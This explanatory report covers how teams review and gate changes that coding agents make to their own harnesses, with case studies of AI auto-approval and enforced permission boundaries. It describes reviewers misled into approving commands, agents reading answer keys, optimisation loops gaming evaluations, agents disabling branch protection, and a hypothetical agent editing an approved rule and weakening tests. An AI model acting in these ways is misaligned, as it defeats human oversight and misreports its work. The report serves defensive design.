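The rule has no effect in a repository that does not require approvals. In one that does, a developer who works alone needs another approver, who no longer always has to be human. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), repositories have been able to let Copilot's code review give an approval that counts since September 2026, although this is off by default.

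When an agent changes its own harness, the prompter should confirm that the change does what they meant, and someone else should decide whether to keep it. This matters more for a harness change than for a single piece of work, because a promoted rule may affect colleagues who never saw the request.

### What makes review better?

Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a change's size and its spread across files affect how hard it is to review and how many defects reviewers find. Those studies predate coding agents, but a short diff is presumably easier to read whoever wrote it. However, splitting a large change into twenty small ones creates twenty requests for approval, which encourages the habit of approving without reading carefully that small diffs were supposed to prevent. A team can avoid some of these requests by running the automated gate first, so that people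 read only the candidates that pass.

Independent tests help by making silent defects visible, so people are much more likely to notice them. The tests need to cover what the agent may have overlooked, so someone other than the agent should choose at least some of the cases. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, telling AI reviewers which behaviour was missing raised one model's detection of the hardest omissions from 53% to 100%, and a much weaker model's from 7% to 100%. The experiment shows that a good list of requirements helps, at least for AI reviewers. It doesn't show how to produce such a list, because the researchers had created the omissions and already knew what was missing.

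Yuan and colleagues' system translates a program into structured plain language, which is easier to read than code. It highlights the lines that seem to conflict with the request and asks the user about them. Depending on the setting, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%. The system also repairs the code and checks it automatically, so better human reading accounts for only part of the gain.

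To reduce anchoring, a team could hide the agent's explanation until the reviewer has read the change and written down what it appears to do. Dissanayake and colleagues cite research on similar measures, called cognitive forcing functions, which make people think about a problem before or while they receive an AI system's advice. Direct evidence for delayed explanations in code review is lacking, so a team that tries this should compare its results with and without the delay.

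Reminders that the agent can be wrong seem to work only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, though that group had only six people. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions had performed. Their checks were better aimed but no more frequent. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

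Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, showing them how their approval rate has changed, and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. A team could also borrow from Anthropic's experiment by occasionally putting a harmful candidate in the review queue, with a block that prevents its promotion. This would remind reviewers that refusals are sometimes necessary. The team could also measure how often its own reviewers catch a bad change to its own agent, which it can't learn from any of these studies.

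### What a signature proves

A recorded approval proves that an authorised account was used to accept a particular version of a change at a particular time, but not that a person accepted it, since an agent may be able to submit an approval through a person's account. If the organisation can establish who approved the change, it knows whom to ask for reasons.

An approval does not show that the reviewer read the change, understood it or was independent of the request that produced it, and it is not good evidence that the code is correct. The time spent on the review is slightly more informative. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. However, a long review time may only mean that the reviewer left the page open.

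A reviewer's approval is more useful if they must also record what they tested and what result would have made them refuse. For example, "I entered a charge and an equal refund, and the balance was zero" describes a check that someone else can repeat, while "Tests pass, looks fine" leaves a later investigator nothing to examine.

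## When may a second AI system approve a change without a person?

People approve many proposals without testing them, so some companies now let a second AI system approve them instead. OpenAI introduced this in April 2026 for individual actions by its coding agent, Codex, and in November Anthropic began offering it to customers for pull requests. In the 1,053-tester study, a classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But a system that outperforms distracted people can still miss too much to approve lasting changes alone.

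### Auto-review in Codex

By default, Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit a specified folder and run local commands, but has no network access. It asks the user before doing anything else, such as downloading a package. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that these requests frustrated users so much that some weakened the protection themselves. Some switched to a mode with no sandbox, and a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python".

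Auto-review sends each of Codex's requests to a separate agent, which considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. The reviewer then approves or denies the action and gives a reason. After a denial, Codex looks for a safer method or asks the user. Repeated denials end the run, which makes it harder for Codex to keep rewording a request until it passes.

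OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The same actions need approval as before, but from a different reviewer.

Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate agent to review actions because the agent doing the work is optimised to finish it and may treat an approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Because the argument depends on the agents having different tasks, it applies even if both use the same model.

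OpenAI illustrates the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, so needed no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| – approved | 713 |
| – denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| – denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted the user. Auto-review reduced the interruptions to three.

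The first row matters most for self-modification because the reviewer never sees those 9,280 actions. If an agent's rules are in a folder that it may edit, and nobody has marked the file as protected, the agent can change its rules inside the sandbox without review. Auto-review was built to approve actions, so a team that wants it to cover promotions has to put the live harness outside the folders that the agent can write to.

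### What a 99% approval rate measures

Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 requests, or 99%, but the approval rate doesn't measure its accuracy. If seven of the requests were dangerous, the rate would be 99% whether Auto-review denied exactly those seven or denied seven harmless requests and approved all the dangerous ones.

OpenAI found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved in March 2026. Trębacz and colleagues present this as a measure of usability because it shows that Auto-review rarely blocks what users would have allowed. Users approve almost everything, so agreeing with them is weak evidence of safety.

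The safety tests measured how often Auto-review denied actions it should deny. They relied heavily on synthetic cases because most real actions are harmless.

| Test | Caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection, where hostile text leads the agent to run malicious code or leak data | 99.3% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

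The prompt-injection figure falls to 90.2% if the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. The researchers say Auto-review mostly allowed these extra cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and the researchers often agreed with that rating. On MonitoringBench, Auto-review was counted as successful if it would have rejected any action in a session, so it could get credit for rejecting a step other than the harmful one.

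Auto-review missed almost one in ten overeager actions. This is the most relevant result for changes to an agent's own harness, because an agent can write a reckless rule without an attacker's involvement.

Its reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, and more powerful models did better in OpenAI's tests. A newer reviewer might therefore miss less, but the team would have to repeat the tests to find out.

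Outside testing also partly supports the feature. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports an evaluation by Trajectory Labs in which prompt injections succeeded 5.83% of the time against Codex with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access. Full access removes both the sandbox and the reviewer, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the reviewer. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude in auto mode.

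OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox.

### Claude Ship

Anthropic's Claude Ship applies the idea to code changes. It combines three agents, which Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* describes:

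| Agent | What it does to a pull request |
|---|---|
| Code Review | Looks for faults, verifies its findings and posts them as comments |
| PR Steward | Repairs faults that reviewers have found, failed checks and merge conflicts, but cannot approve or merge |
| Claude Approvals | Approves the change if the team's policy allows it, or requires a person |

When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call". Claude Approvals, which is in beta, changes this for teams that turn it on. According to documentation cited in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), a change can reach the shared code without a person touching it, given a suitable policy and GitHub's automatic merging.

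The team writes the policy in ordinary language and keeps it as a file in the repository. A team might allow Claude to approve corrections to documentation if Code Review has found nothing serious, but require a person for anything that affects logins. The policy can also use classifiers that the team defines in plain language. Anyone who can edit the file can change which proposals need a person, so the file needs protection too.

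Because GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the required number, Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* warns that separation of duties holds only if branch protection requires a person's approval.

Separating repair from approval is useful because repairs can introduce faults. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports a small test on 15 tasks that an agent had already solved. An AI reviewer raised issues in eight of them, and in six of those it asked only for more tests. When a second agent acted on the comments, it left most solutions working but broke one by changing more than the comment had asked for. An approval given before such a repair doesn't cover the repaired code, so the approver has to judge the final version.

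Dividing the work prevents PR Steward from approving its own repairs, but all three of Anthropic's agents are built on Claude, so they may still miss the same errors.

### Observe-only mode

Anthropic recommends that most customers start Claude Approvals in observe-only mode, in which it reports the decisions it would make but approves nothing. People keep approving changes, and the team can compare their decisions with Claude's.

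Comparing Claude's decisions with a human reviewer's is most useful where they disagree. If Claude would have approved a change that the reviewer refused, the policy probably has a dangerous gap. When the reviewer immediately approves a change that Claude would have sent to a person, the extra review would only have taken some time. A single agreement rate counts both kinds of disagreement the same way.

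Claude and the reviewer can agree and both be wrong, so the team should check which changes later caused problems. The team should also hide Claude's decision until the reviewer has decided, to avoid influencing the reviewer.

A short trial without mistakes does not prove much. If Claude would have approved 30 changes and all 30 turned out to be sound, the true rate of bad approvals could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 sound changes, the upper limit is about 1%. These limits apply only to the kinds of change included in the trial. The team would learn little about changes to an agent's tools from a trial that consists mostly of documentation fixes.

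The web-hosting company Vercel began in a similar way before letting an AI system approve low-risk pull requests in its largest repository. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a first phase in which a classifier labelled every pull request but its labels had no effect. The company revised the classifier's instructions for about three weeks before the labels were accurate enough. In the second phase, engineers could see the labels and report mistakes. The system started approving pull requests only in the third phase.

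### The Claude Code team's risk tiers

Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, a harness for Claude. The team that maintains Claude Code therefore decides every day whether to accept a model's changes to its own harness, although engineers direct much of that work. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), published on 15 October, describes the team's procedure.

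Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. Each pull request then goes through required tests, a review for bugs and a separate security review. In the bug review, several agents search in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

A classifier then reads the change and assigns one of three tiers. The Japanese technology site @IT gives the team's examples:

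| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier checks for changes that need a person's approval even though their tier doesn't require it. It can catch the first classifier's mistakes, but it helps less if the two tend to make the same ones.

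The most relevant part of the table for self-modifying agents is the system prompt, which the team puts in the same tier as the updater even though it is ordinary text.

Osmani, Lunt and Wang want most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. If that person asked Claude for the change, nobody else has confirmed that it is a good idea. According to Spargo, in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, a team can choose a stricter rule by not counting the author toward the human approvals that its policy requires.

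After approval, a queue repeats the checks on the latest version of the code with the change applied. This can catch two changes that work separately but fail together, if a test covers the combination. Anthropic's employees usually use new behaviour first, and public releases go to the "latest" channel before the stable one. A change merged without a person's approval therefore doesn't reach all users immediately, and engineers can often turn it off without a new release.

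### What the falling revert rate shows

According to the same post, the number of merged pull requests in Claude Code's codebase more than doubled between June and September 2026. The share that the team later had to revert fell by more than 40%. These are Anthropic's own figures, and The Tech Portal notes that nobody has checked them independently.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much AI approval contributed, because there was no comparison group and the team relied on many other safeguards. In the announcement quoted by ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, Anthropic calls Claude's review "one layer of a broader process". Better models, more tests or better instructions could have reduced the share of bad changes even if the approver had stayed the same.

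A growing number of small, safe changes would also lower the share. If the team merged its usual number of risky changes and added hundreds of documentation fixes, the percentage would fall even though the risky changes were no better. And the number of reverts may have increased. Exactly twice as many merges with a revert rate exactly 40% lower would mean

$$2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$$

times as many reverts as before.

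The revert rate also misses some failures. If engineers turn off a faulty feature with a switch, or repair it with a new change, they may never revert the original change. The team therefore tracks incidents too, but the 40% figure covers only reverts.

Vercel's data are better because they include a comparison group. Vercel reverted none of 671 low-risk pull requests that merged without human review, and two of 513 low-risk ones that a person reviewed. With so few reverts, the difference could easily be chance. If both groups had the same underlying revert rate, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

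Engineers could still ask for a review of a low-risk change, and 43% of these changes got one, so the reviewed and unreviewed groups were not random. Engineers may have asked when they were less sure of their work, which would make the unreviewed group look safer.

The result is also weaker evidence of the AI system's ability to find faults than it might seem. Vercel's classifier estimates how risky a change is, and the system approves the change if the risk is low. It may have succeeded because few styling and documentation changes need reverting, whoever approves them. Human review wasn't a demanding comparison either, since people had approved over half of the earlier pull requests without a comment.

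Phamous and colleagues report that the average time to merge fell from 29 to 10.9 hours, and that reviewers started on large, high-risk changes in 9 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers also raised security concerns more often. Leaving people out of some decisions therefore seems to have helped them with others, but it did not make them reliable. The only rollback linked to an incident during the trial involved a change that the classifier had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

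### Do related models miss the same faults?

In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Of the 377 participants, 325 completed the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

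In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged, so the 47% figure doesn't mean that agents approve code alone in that share of organisations. The 47% may include reviews in a fresh session as well as in the session where the agent wrote the code.

The main objection to such reviews is that related models share blind spots. Models often agree on the same wrong answer, and some favour code from their own family. The Claude Code team's experience shows that reviewers can also miss problems for other reasons.

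@IT reports that Claude reviewed and repaired one pull request more than 50 times overnight. The team traced the lines that the reviewer had repeatedly flagged and found that about 59% were already there at the first review. Since the reviewer found these faults later, the model was able to detect them and had just happened to miss them at first. Another pass by the same model can catch faults of this kind.

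This is reassuring about related models but not about a single clean review, since a review with no comments may only mean that the reviewer has not found the faults yet. Repeating reviews endlessly isn't practical, and the team changed its rules to make reviews finish sooner. The share of internal pull requests that passed after one round of review and repair rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. Fewer rounds save time but can also mean that the reviewer finds fewer old faults, so the team measures both the number of rounds and how many known bugs the reviewer catches.

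If a model misses a fault every time, running it again won't help, and something other than the model has to reveal the fault. The Claude Code team collects pull requests that caused incidents or that it had to revert, and engineers who know the code confirm what went wrong. The AI reviewer runs against this collection every day, and the team scores it again whenever someone changes its model, tools or instructions.

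A test built from real failures is good because it includes faults that the models missed. But it includes only failures that someone eventually noticed, so it might never include a change that makes an agent worse at rare tasks without causing an obvious failure.

In Auto-review, OpenAI's reviewer caught over 90% of the test cases in each category, which is some evidence that related models can check each other. However, deleting data or sending secrets to an outside server looks dangerous whoever does it, and faulty logic is harder to recognise. In the BOBA tests described earlier, none of ten models distinguished correct from incorrect programs well enough to serve as an approval gate.

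Data from ordinary projects do not show that AI review is generally reliable. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study by Zhong, Noei and colleagues of 1.02 million pull requests in 207 GitHub projects. It concludes that faster review with AI is not necessarily better.

An AI reviewer's blind spots do much less damage if it can block changes but not approve them. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, uses a reviewer that withholds approval when a change breaks certain mandatory engineering rules. It has flagged close to 230,000 violations and withheld approval for almost 16,000 of them. If a reviewer that can approve changes alone misses a fault, the fault goes live. If a person still has to approve the change, the team is no worse off than it would be without the reviewer, unless that person relies on it and reads less carefully.

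An AI system may therefore be good enough to assist human reviewers before it is good enough to replace them. Before letting it replace them, an organisation needs to know how often the system misses faults in the kind of change it will approve. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, so most would have trouble measuring this.

### When the tier is wrong

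Tiers move much of the responsibility from the reviewer to the classifier, because a dangerous change placed in the low tier may never reach a person, however careful the reviewers are. Placing a sound change in the high tier only leads to an unnecessary review.

Vercel's classifier labelled 92% of security changes and 93% of changes that affect data integrity as high risk. At these rates, it would label about 80 of every 1,000 security changes as low risk. Vercel reduces this risk with two rules that override the classifier. Any pull request that changes 100 or more files counts as high risk, and changes to protected files always need a person.

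The AI reviewer may still catch a dangerous change in the wrong tier. Suppose the classifier puts 8% of dangerous changes in the low tier and the reviewer misses 30% of those. Both checks then fail for

$$0.08 \times 0.30 = 0.024,$$

or 2.4% of dangerous changes. But 30% may be too optimistic even if that is the reviewer's usual miss rate, because the changes that fooled the classifier are not typical. A subtle fault can make a change look harmless to both. If the reviewer missed all of them, 8% would get through. A low miss rate for each check, measured separately, therefore doesn't guarantee that both will rarely fail together.

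Changes to an agent's harness are easy to put in the wrong tier because many look like documentation. For example, adding "If a test fails twice, skip it and continue" to a text file changes one line and no code. A classifier that judges risk by file type could label this change low risk, although it might make the agent ignore real failures in every project. A change's description can also mislead. Vercel's classifier reads the title and description but must first quote lines from the diff, so that it bases its decision on what the change does. But in this example, the quoted line would look as harmless as the description.

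A fixed rule based on the file's location is more reliable. A team can list the files that its agents load as instructions and require a person to approve every change to them, regardless of the classifier's output.

The same problem arises before anyone writes code. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes a security review in which teams can approve their own projects if Claude rates the launch as low risk. This saves security specialists time, but if the rating is wrong, they may never see a project that needed their review.

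### Which harness changes could skip a person?

A change to an agent's own harness is a reasonable candidate for approval without a person if it affects little and the team can remove it completely. For example, if a note about one project's test command is wrong, the agent wastes some time in that project until someone deletes the note. The automated gate should still run first, and the team should already have tested the AI reviewer on bad notes of the same kind.

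A person needs to approve any rule that applies to every project, however short, and any new tool that other tools will soon depend on. Changes to an agent's permissions or approval policy never belong in the low tier.

A team also needs a way to withdraw the AI system's authority if results get worse. Vercel decided in advance to end its trial if either the revert rate, usually 1.7%, or the number of rollbacks per week more than tripled. The Claude Code team has no mechanism yet to automatically tighten approvals when reverts or incidents increase, and its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person. CodeRabbit sets the limit for each engineer. Its chief executive told Kerner that anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review must have a person review their work until their record improves.

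These limits take effect only after someone has noticed the harm. A team can find mistakes earlier by having people read a random sample of the changes that merged without human review. The team can also use the sample to estimate directly how often the classifier skips human review when it shouldn't, which it can't do from revert rates.

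## How is the boundary enforced against the agent it governs?

Every procedure described so far, from regression gates to risk tiers, works only if the agent cannot bypass it. The easiest limit to set is an instruction, such as "Never merge your own changes". Models usually follow such instructions, but the agent must follow this one every time it applies, whatever else is in its context.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small example of an agent not following an instruction in its prompt. The prompt emphatically told the agent to read a reference file before continuing. In four test cases the agent had no file tools, and it kept trying to read the file until it ran out of time. Adding an instruction not to call missing tools fixed two cases. The other two worked only after almost the same text appeared at the top of the section, marked as overriding the rest. An agent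 that keeps adding rules to its own prompt could therefore weaken a ban without editing it.

Text that an agent reads cannot give it a permission it lacks, however the text is worded and wherever it appears. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents, developed at Amazon, and gives the example of a file in a repository that tells the agent it may push to the main branch. The model may try to push because of the file, but the push fails because the agent's permissions are in a separate record that it cannot write to. This holds even if hostile text fully controls the model, although the model can still do damage with the permissions it has.

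The difference matters more for a self-modifying agent than for others, because its instructions are among the things it can change.

### The parts of an enforced boundary

The proposer, approver and executor each need their own account, because a repository grants permissions to accounts. An agent that works through a developer's account can do whatever that developer can. At the startup Bashi AI, agents working through an administrator's account turned off branch protection for individual merges, according to Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026).

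The executor proves its identity with a credential, such as a key or an access token. The proposer should never hold this credential or be able to read it, because an agent that can read a key can also copy it. The environment where the gate tests a candidate must not contain the credential either, because testing runs the candidate's code before anyone has approved it. Eisenach and colleagues note that even compiling a program can run code that its author supplied. If that code can reach the credential, the candidate could promote itself during the test.

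An approval must also be tied to one exact revision. L3M does this for Makefiles, which list the commands that build a program. When a person approves a Makefile, L3M records a hash, a short code calculated from the content that in practice changes if even one character does. The hash covers the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. L3M later runs the commands only if the hash still matches, so any edit to these files cancels the approval. Eisenach and colleagues compare this to an operating system rule that a region of memory may be writable or executable, but not both at once.

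The agent must not be able to write to the gate, the test set or the log, and it should not be able to read the expected answers. In some of Wahi's early runs, agents could open saved results that contained those answers, and they scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. Without access to those files, the score was 68.1%.

### A candidate edited after approval

Suppose a coding agent proposes the rule "If a test fails because of a network timeout, run it once more." The rule passes the automated gate and a reviewer approves it. Before the merge, the agent sees another test fail and changes the rule to "If a test fails, run it again until it passes." The new version would hide real but intermittent faults.

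| What the agent might do next | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Leave the edited rule in the approved pull request | The approval names the earlier revision, so the new one has none |
| Push the edit just after the last check, moments before the merge | The executor requests the approved revision by its hash, and the merge fails if the branch has moved on |
| Approve the new revision itself | Its account is not on the list of approvers |
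| Merge the new revision, or copy it into the live harness | Its account can write only to its own branch, and it does not hold the executor's credential |
| Weaken a test that the new rule fails, or alter the log to show an approval | The tests and the log are outside the folders it can write to |
| Keep the approved rule but edit a second file that the rule tells it to follow | The approval's hash covers that file too |

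Unless approval is tied to a specific revision, separate accounts would not prevent the simplest of these. After the reviewer approved the pull request, the executor would merge whatever it now contained, including any changes made since the approval. This could happen even if the agent intended no deception.

The disadvantage is that harmless edits also cancel approvals. Correcting a spelling mistake or updating the branch with colleagues' latest work creates a new revision. A team can save time by showing the reviewer only what has changed since the last approval. But reviewers who get used to approving small updates with little scrutiny would approve the edited rule too.

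### PROCTOR, a pipeline with one executor

Wahi built a complete system, PROCTOR, on this kind of separation. PROCTOR improves the prompts of other agents, most of which review contracts and legal documents. It replaced simpler loops that had a model rewrite a prompt and kept whichever version scored best.

Those loops went wrong in several ways:

- An evaluation program replaced unreadable output with a middling default score. The default happened to be closer to the reference scores than the model's real ratings, so the loop promoted a prompt that had lost its instructions.
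- An import error labelled some faulty contracts as acceptable. The loop then deleted correct rules from the prompt so that the agent would agree with the labels.
- A prompt filled the agent's explanations with terms that the model judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had not become any better at finding defects.

In each case, the search moved toward a mistake in the evaluation because that was the easiest way to raise the score. Wahi concludes that a model judge can advise on a change but should not make the final decision.

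PROCTOR divides the work between four roles:

| Role | What it does | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Reads the prompt and the failed cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not suggest wording | None |
| Optimizer | Turns the diagnosis into a small patch to the prompt | None |
| Auditor | Reads the patch and approves or rejects it | None |
| Orchestrator | Runs the tests, applies or reverts patches and keeps the records | All |

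The critic, optimizer and auditor only receive and return text. They cannot open files, run the evaluation or start other agents, and they begin each iteration with no memory of previous iterations. The optimizer cannot apply the patches it writes, and the auditor can reject a patch but not rewrite it.

Before the auditor sees a patch, the orchestrator runs four mechanical checks. The patch may add at most one example and normally make at most two edits to the instructions. It may not tell the target agent to read files or run commands. The patched prompt must still load correctly and ask for the same output format as before.

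For a patch $c$ to the current prompt $S$, the acceptance rule is

$$M(c) = 1, \qquad A(c) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(S + c) \ge R(S),$$

where $M$ is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, $A$ is 1 if the auditor approves it, and $R$ is the pass rate on the training cases. The orchestrator applies the patch only if $M$ and $A$ are both 1, then runs the training cases again and keeps the patch only if the pass rate has not fallen. The auditor cannot overrule a failed mechanical check. After a rejection, the optimizer gets the reason and may try again, up to three times for each kind of rejection. If it still fails, the orchestrator restores the last good prompt.

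The condition on $R$ is weaker than the gates described earlier, because it allows a patch to break as many cases as it repairs. PROCTOR also measures the pass rate on cases that the other roles never see, but a poor result only triggers a warning.

### What PROCTOR's checks caught

In about 50 iterations over ten sets of cases, the checks rejected or reverted 13 patches:

| Reason | Patches |
|---|---|
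| The pass rate fell after the patch went in | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| The patch replaced the instructions with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed a case that no honest analysis can pass | 1 |

The expected answer to the impossible case is deliberately wrong, so an agent that gives that answer has probably found the answer key.

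Wahi counts all 13 as bad promotions that were prevented, which is too generous. In both patches with too many examples, the optimizer followed its instructions, which allowed three examples, while the check allowed only one. The last two rows appear to describe early incidents that led to the design. Wahi says the automated gate promoted the placeholder and a person caught it. That leaves nine clear successes, or roughly one for every five or six iterations.

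The auditor had approved all six patches that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%. This supports Wahi's decision to let test results override the auditor. These figures exclude the patches the auditor rejected, so it is unclear how much the auditor contributed.

The evidence for the design as a whole is thin. Wahi did not compare PROCTOR with a similar loop that lacked separate roles. Most of the sets had fewer than 20 cases, each result comes from one run, and the system is not public. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 unseen ones. The gain on unseen cases amounts to only two cases, though Wahi considers the result good evidence that the improvement carries over to new cases.

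Separating the roles adds little computation for a team that already tests its agent's changes. In the one run with full records, the critic, optimizer and auditor together used about 15,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while testing used about 45 million.

Two weaknesses remain. The optimizer retains the auditor's objections during retries, so it may learn to satisfy the auditor without improving the patch. The orchestrator also has every permission the other roles lack. Wahi chose this so that every important action passes through one place where the checks apply, but describes the orchestrator as an agent. If a language model decides when to run the checks, something outside that model must prevent it from applying a patch without them.

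### PACE and its uneditable functions

*PACE* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach and forbids edits to particular functions. PACE lets a small language model rewrite its own prompt and the code that controls how it samples, checks and repairs its answers. A gate keeps a proposed code edit only if it raises the validation score by more than a set margin, normally 2 percentage points.

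If the model tries to change or delete either of the two functions through which the agent calls a language model, the editing tool returns an error and discards the edit. The tool also rejects code that would interfere with the evaluation's timing or logging.

The gate does help. Two models proposed 306 code edits across four benchmarks, and 35 of the edits would not run. The gate accepted 187 of the rest and rejected 84, and 80 of the rejected edits had shown no improvement. In a separate test without the gate, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 72.3% on an instruction-following benchmark and from 88.9% to 88.3% on multiple-choice questions.

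The best size for the margin is less certain. Ling and colleagues report slightly worse results with a margin of 5 points than with 2. But their appendix describes a gate that uses 12 validation cases, which makes each case worth 8.3 points, so both margins would lead to the same decisions. Unless the gate used larger samples in that test, the difference is probably due to chance.

PACE's boundary has several gaps. The list of uneditable functions does not include the gate. The editing tool is meant for the part of the program that solves tasks, which may put the gate out of reach, but the paper does not list this as a safeguard. The model can also run Python and shell commands, so the editing tool's refusal to change a function protects it only if the model cannot change it another way. The model can also choose how to select the examples used for later validation, which gives it some influence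 over its own test.

Ling and colleagues do not report any model exploiting these gaps. Their safeguards are designed for a small model that makes clumsy edits, and the results show that they work for that purpose. A more capable model, or one under more pressure to raise its score, would need limits that apply to all of its tools.

### L3M and the separate evaluator

L3M limits the agent's permissions but lets it change much more of its own code. An agent can write itself a new tool, which becomes available the next time the agent starts, without anyone's approval. L3M is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Each new tool must declare the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or fetching web pages. L3M rejects a tool that uses anything it has not declared, and it offers the model only tools that fit the agent's existing permissions.

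An agent can start other agents, but it can't give them wider permissions than its own, and it can't grant itself permissions. When several agents share a prompt, each can edit its own copy, but only a person can publish a new shared version.

This design addresses the permissions argument for separating proposer and approver, because a self-written tool cannot loosen the agent's limits, but it does not address shared errors. A tool that searches a project for unfinished work might stay within its permissions and still miss half of that work. Eisenach and colleagues state that their proofs cover what a tool can do, not whether its results are right, so a team would still need a regression gate.

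When an agent tries to improve L3M itself, Lean rejects any change that breaks one of the system's proved safety properties. But the agent could also weaken the property, and the changed program would then pass. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than the optimizer to control the specification and the evaluation criteria, under separate permissions. They also want every candidate checked for new assumptions in its proofs. These measures protect the standard for judging a change, whereas PACE's list protects the functions that call the model. So far they are only recommendations, since the paper reports no experiment in which an agent improved L3M or another agent in this way.

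Tight permissions reduce what an agent can do. Eisenach and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 command-line tasks:

| Set-up | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command line, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M without a command line | 27.0% |

The researchers attribute the gap between Claude Code and L3M to a lack of tuning. The difference between the two L3M rows shows the effect of the restriction itself, because only the set of tools changed. They emphasise that the restricted agent still solved about two-thirds as many tasks as the unrestricted one. The drop in successful individual attempts was larger, from 34 to 18.

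Giving the agent an unrestricted command line would undo much of the protection. In L3M, this access requires a permission that people can withhold. An agent with that permission could edit the record of its own permissions with a single command, and only a review of that command could prevent this.

### Changes to the gate itself

Proposals to change the gate, the approval policy or the permissions are the hardest to handle, and they can be right. In the credit-screening simulation, for example, an agent could reasonably have proposed raising the limit on regressions from 0.5% to 1%, since the lower limit sometimes blocked the correct repair.

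The existing gate cannot evaluate that proposal. It compares the agent's answers on past cases, and a new limit changes none of them, so the gate would find no regressions even if the agent proposed a limit of 50%. Building a second gate to check changes to the first doesn't solve the problem, because the agent might then propose a change to the second gate, and the team would need a third. Letting a gate approve its own replacement is no better, because a gate that wrongly admits a weaker version will then admit still weaker ones.

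This regress usually ends with a small set of controls that only people may change. In L3M, only people can set an agent family's original permissions, approve Makefiles, publish shared prompts and supply credentials. For promotion, the set should cover everything an agent should never promote changes to, such as its permissions, the scoring code and the logs, as well as the gate's thresholds and the promotion credential.

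L3M still requires trust in the people who set the permissions, and in software that includes the Lean compiler and the Linux kernel. But the permissions and software rarely have to change, so people can examine each change closely.

Some controls look like ordinary project files. Claude Approvals, for example, reads its policy from a file in the repository. According to GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026), an agent can change the configuration of the system that tests and deploys code, sometimes without a person reviewing each step. Branch protection that requires a test gives little security if the agent can redefine that test. The system must therefore check each pull request against the rules already in the shared code, because a pull request checked against its own rules could delete a test it would have failed.

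The agent can still draft a change to the gate. A person can then run the old and new gates on the same past candidates, including some known to be harmful, and read the ones where the results differ. With the proposed 1% limit, this would show which additional candidates the new gate would have let through. If the person approves the change, they make it from an account that no agent can use.

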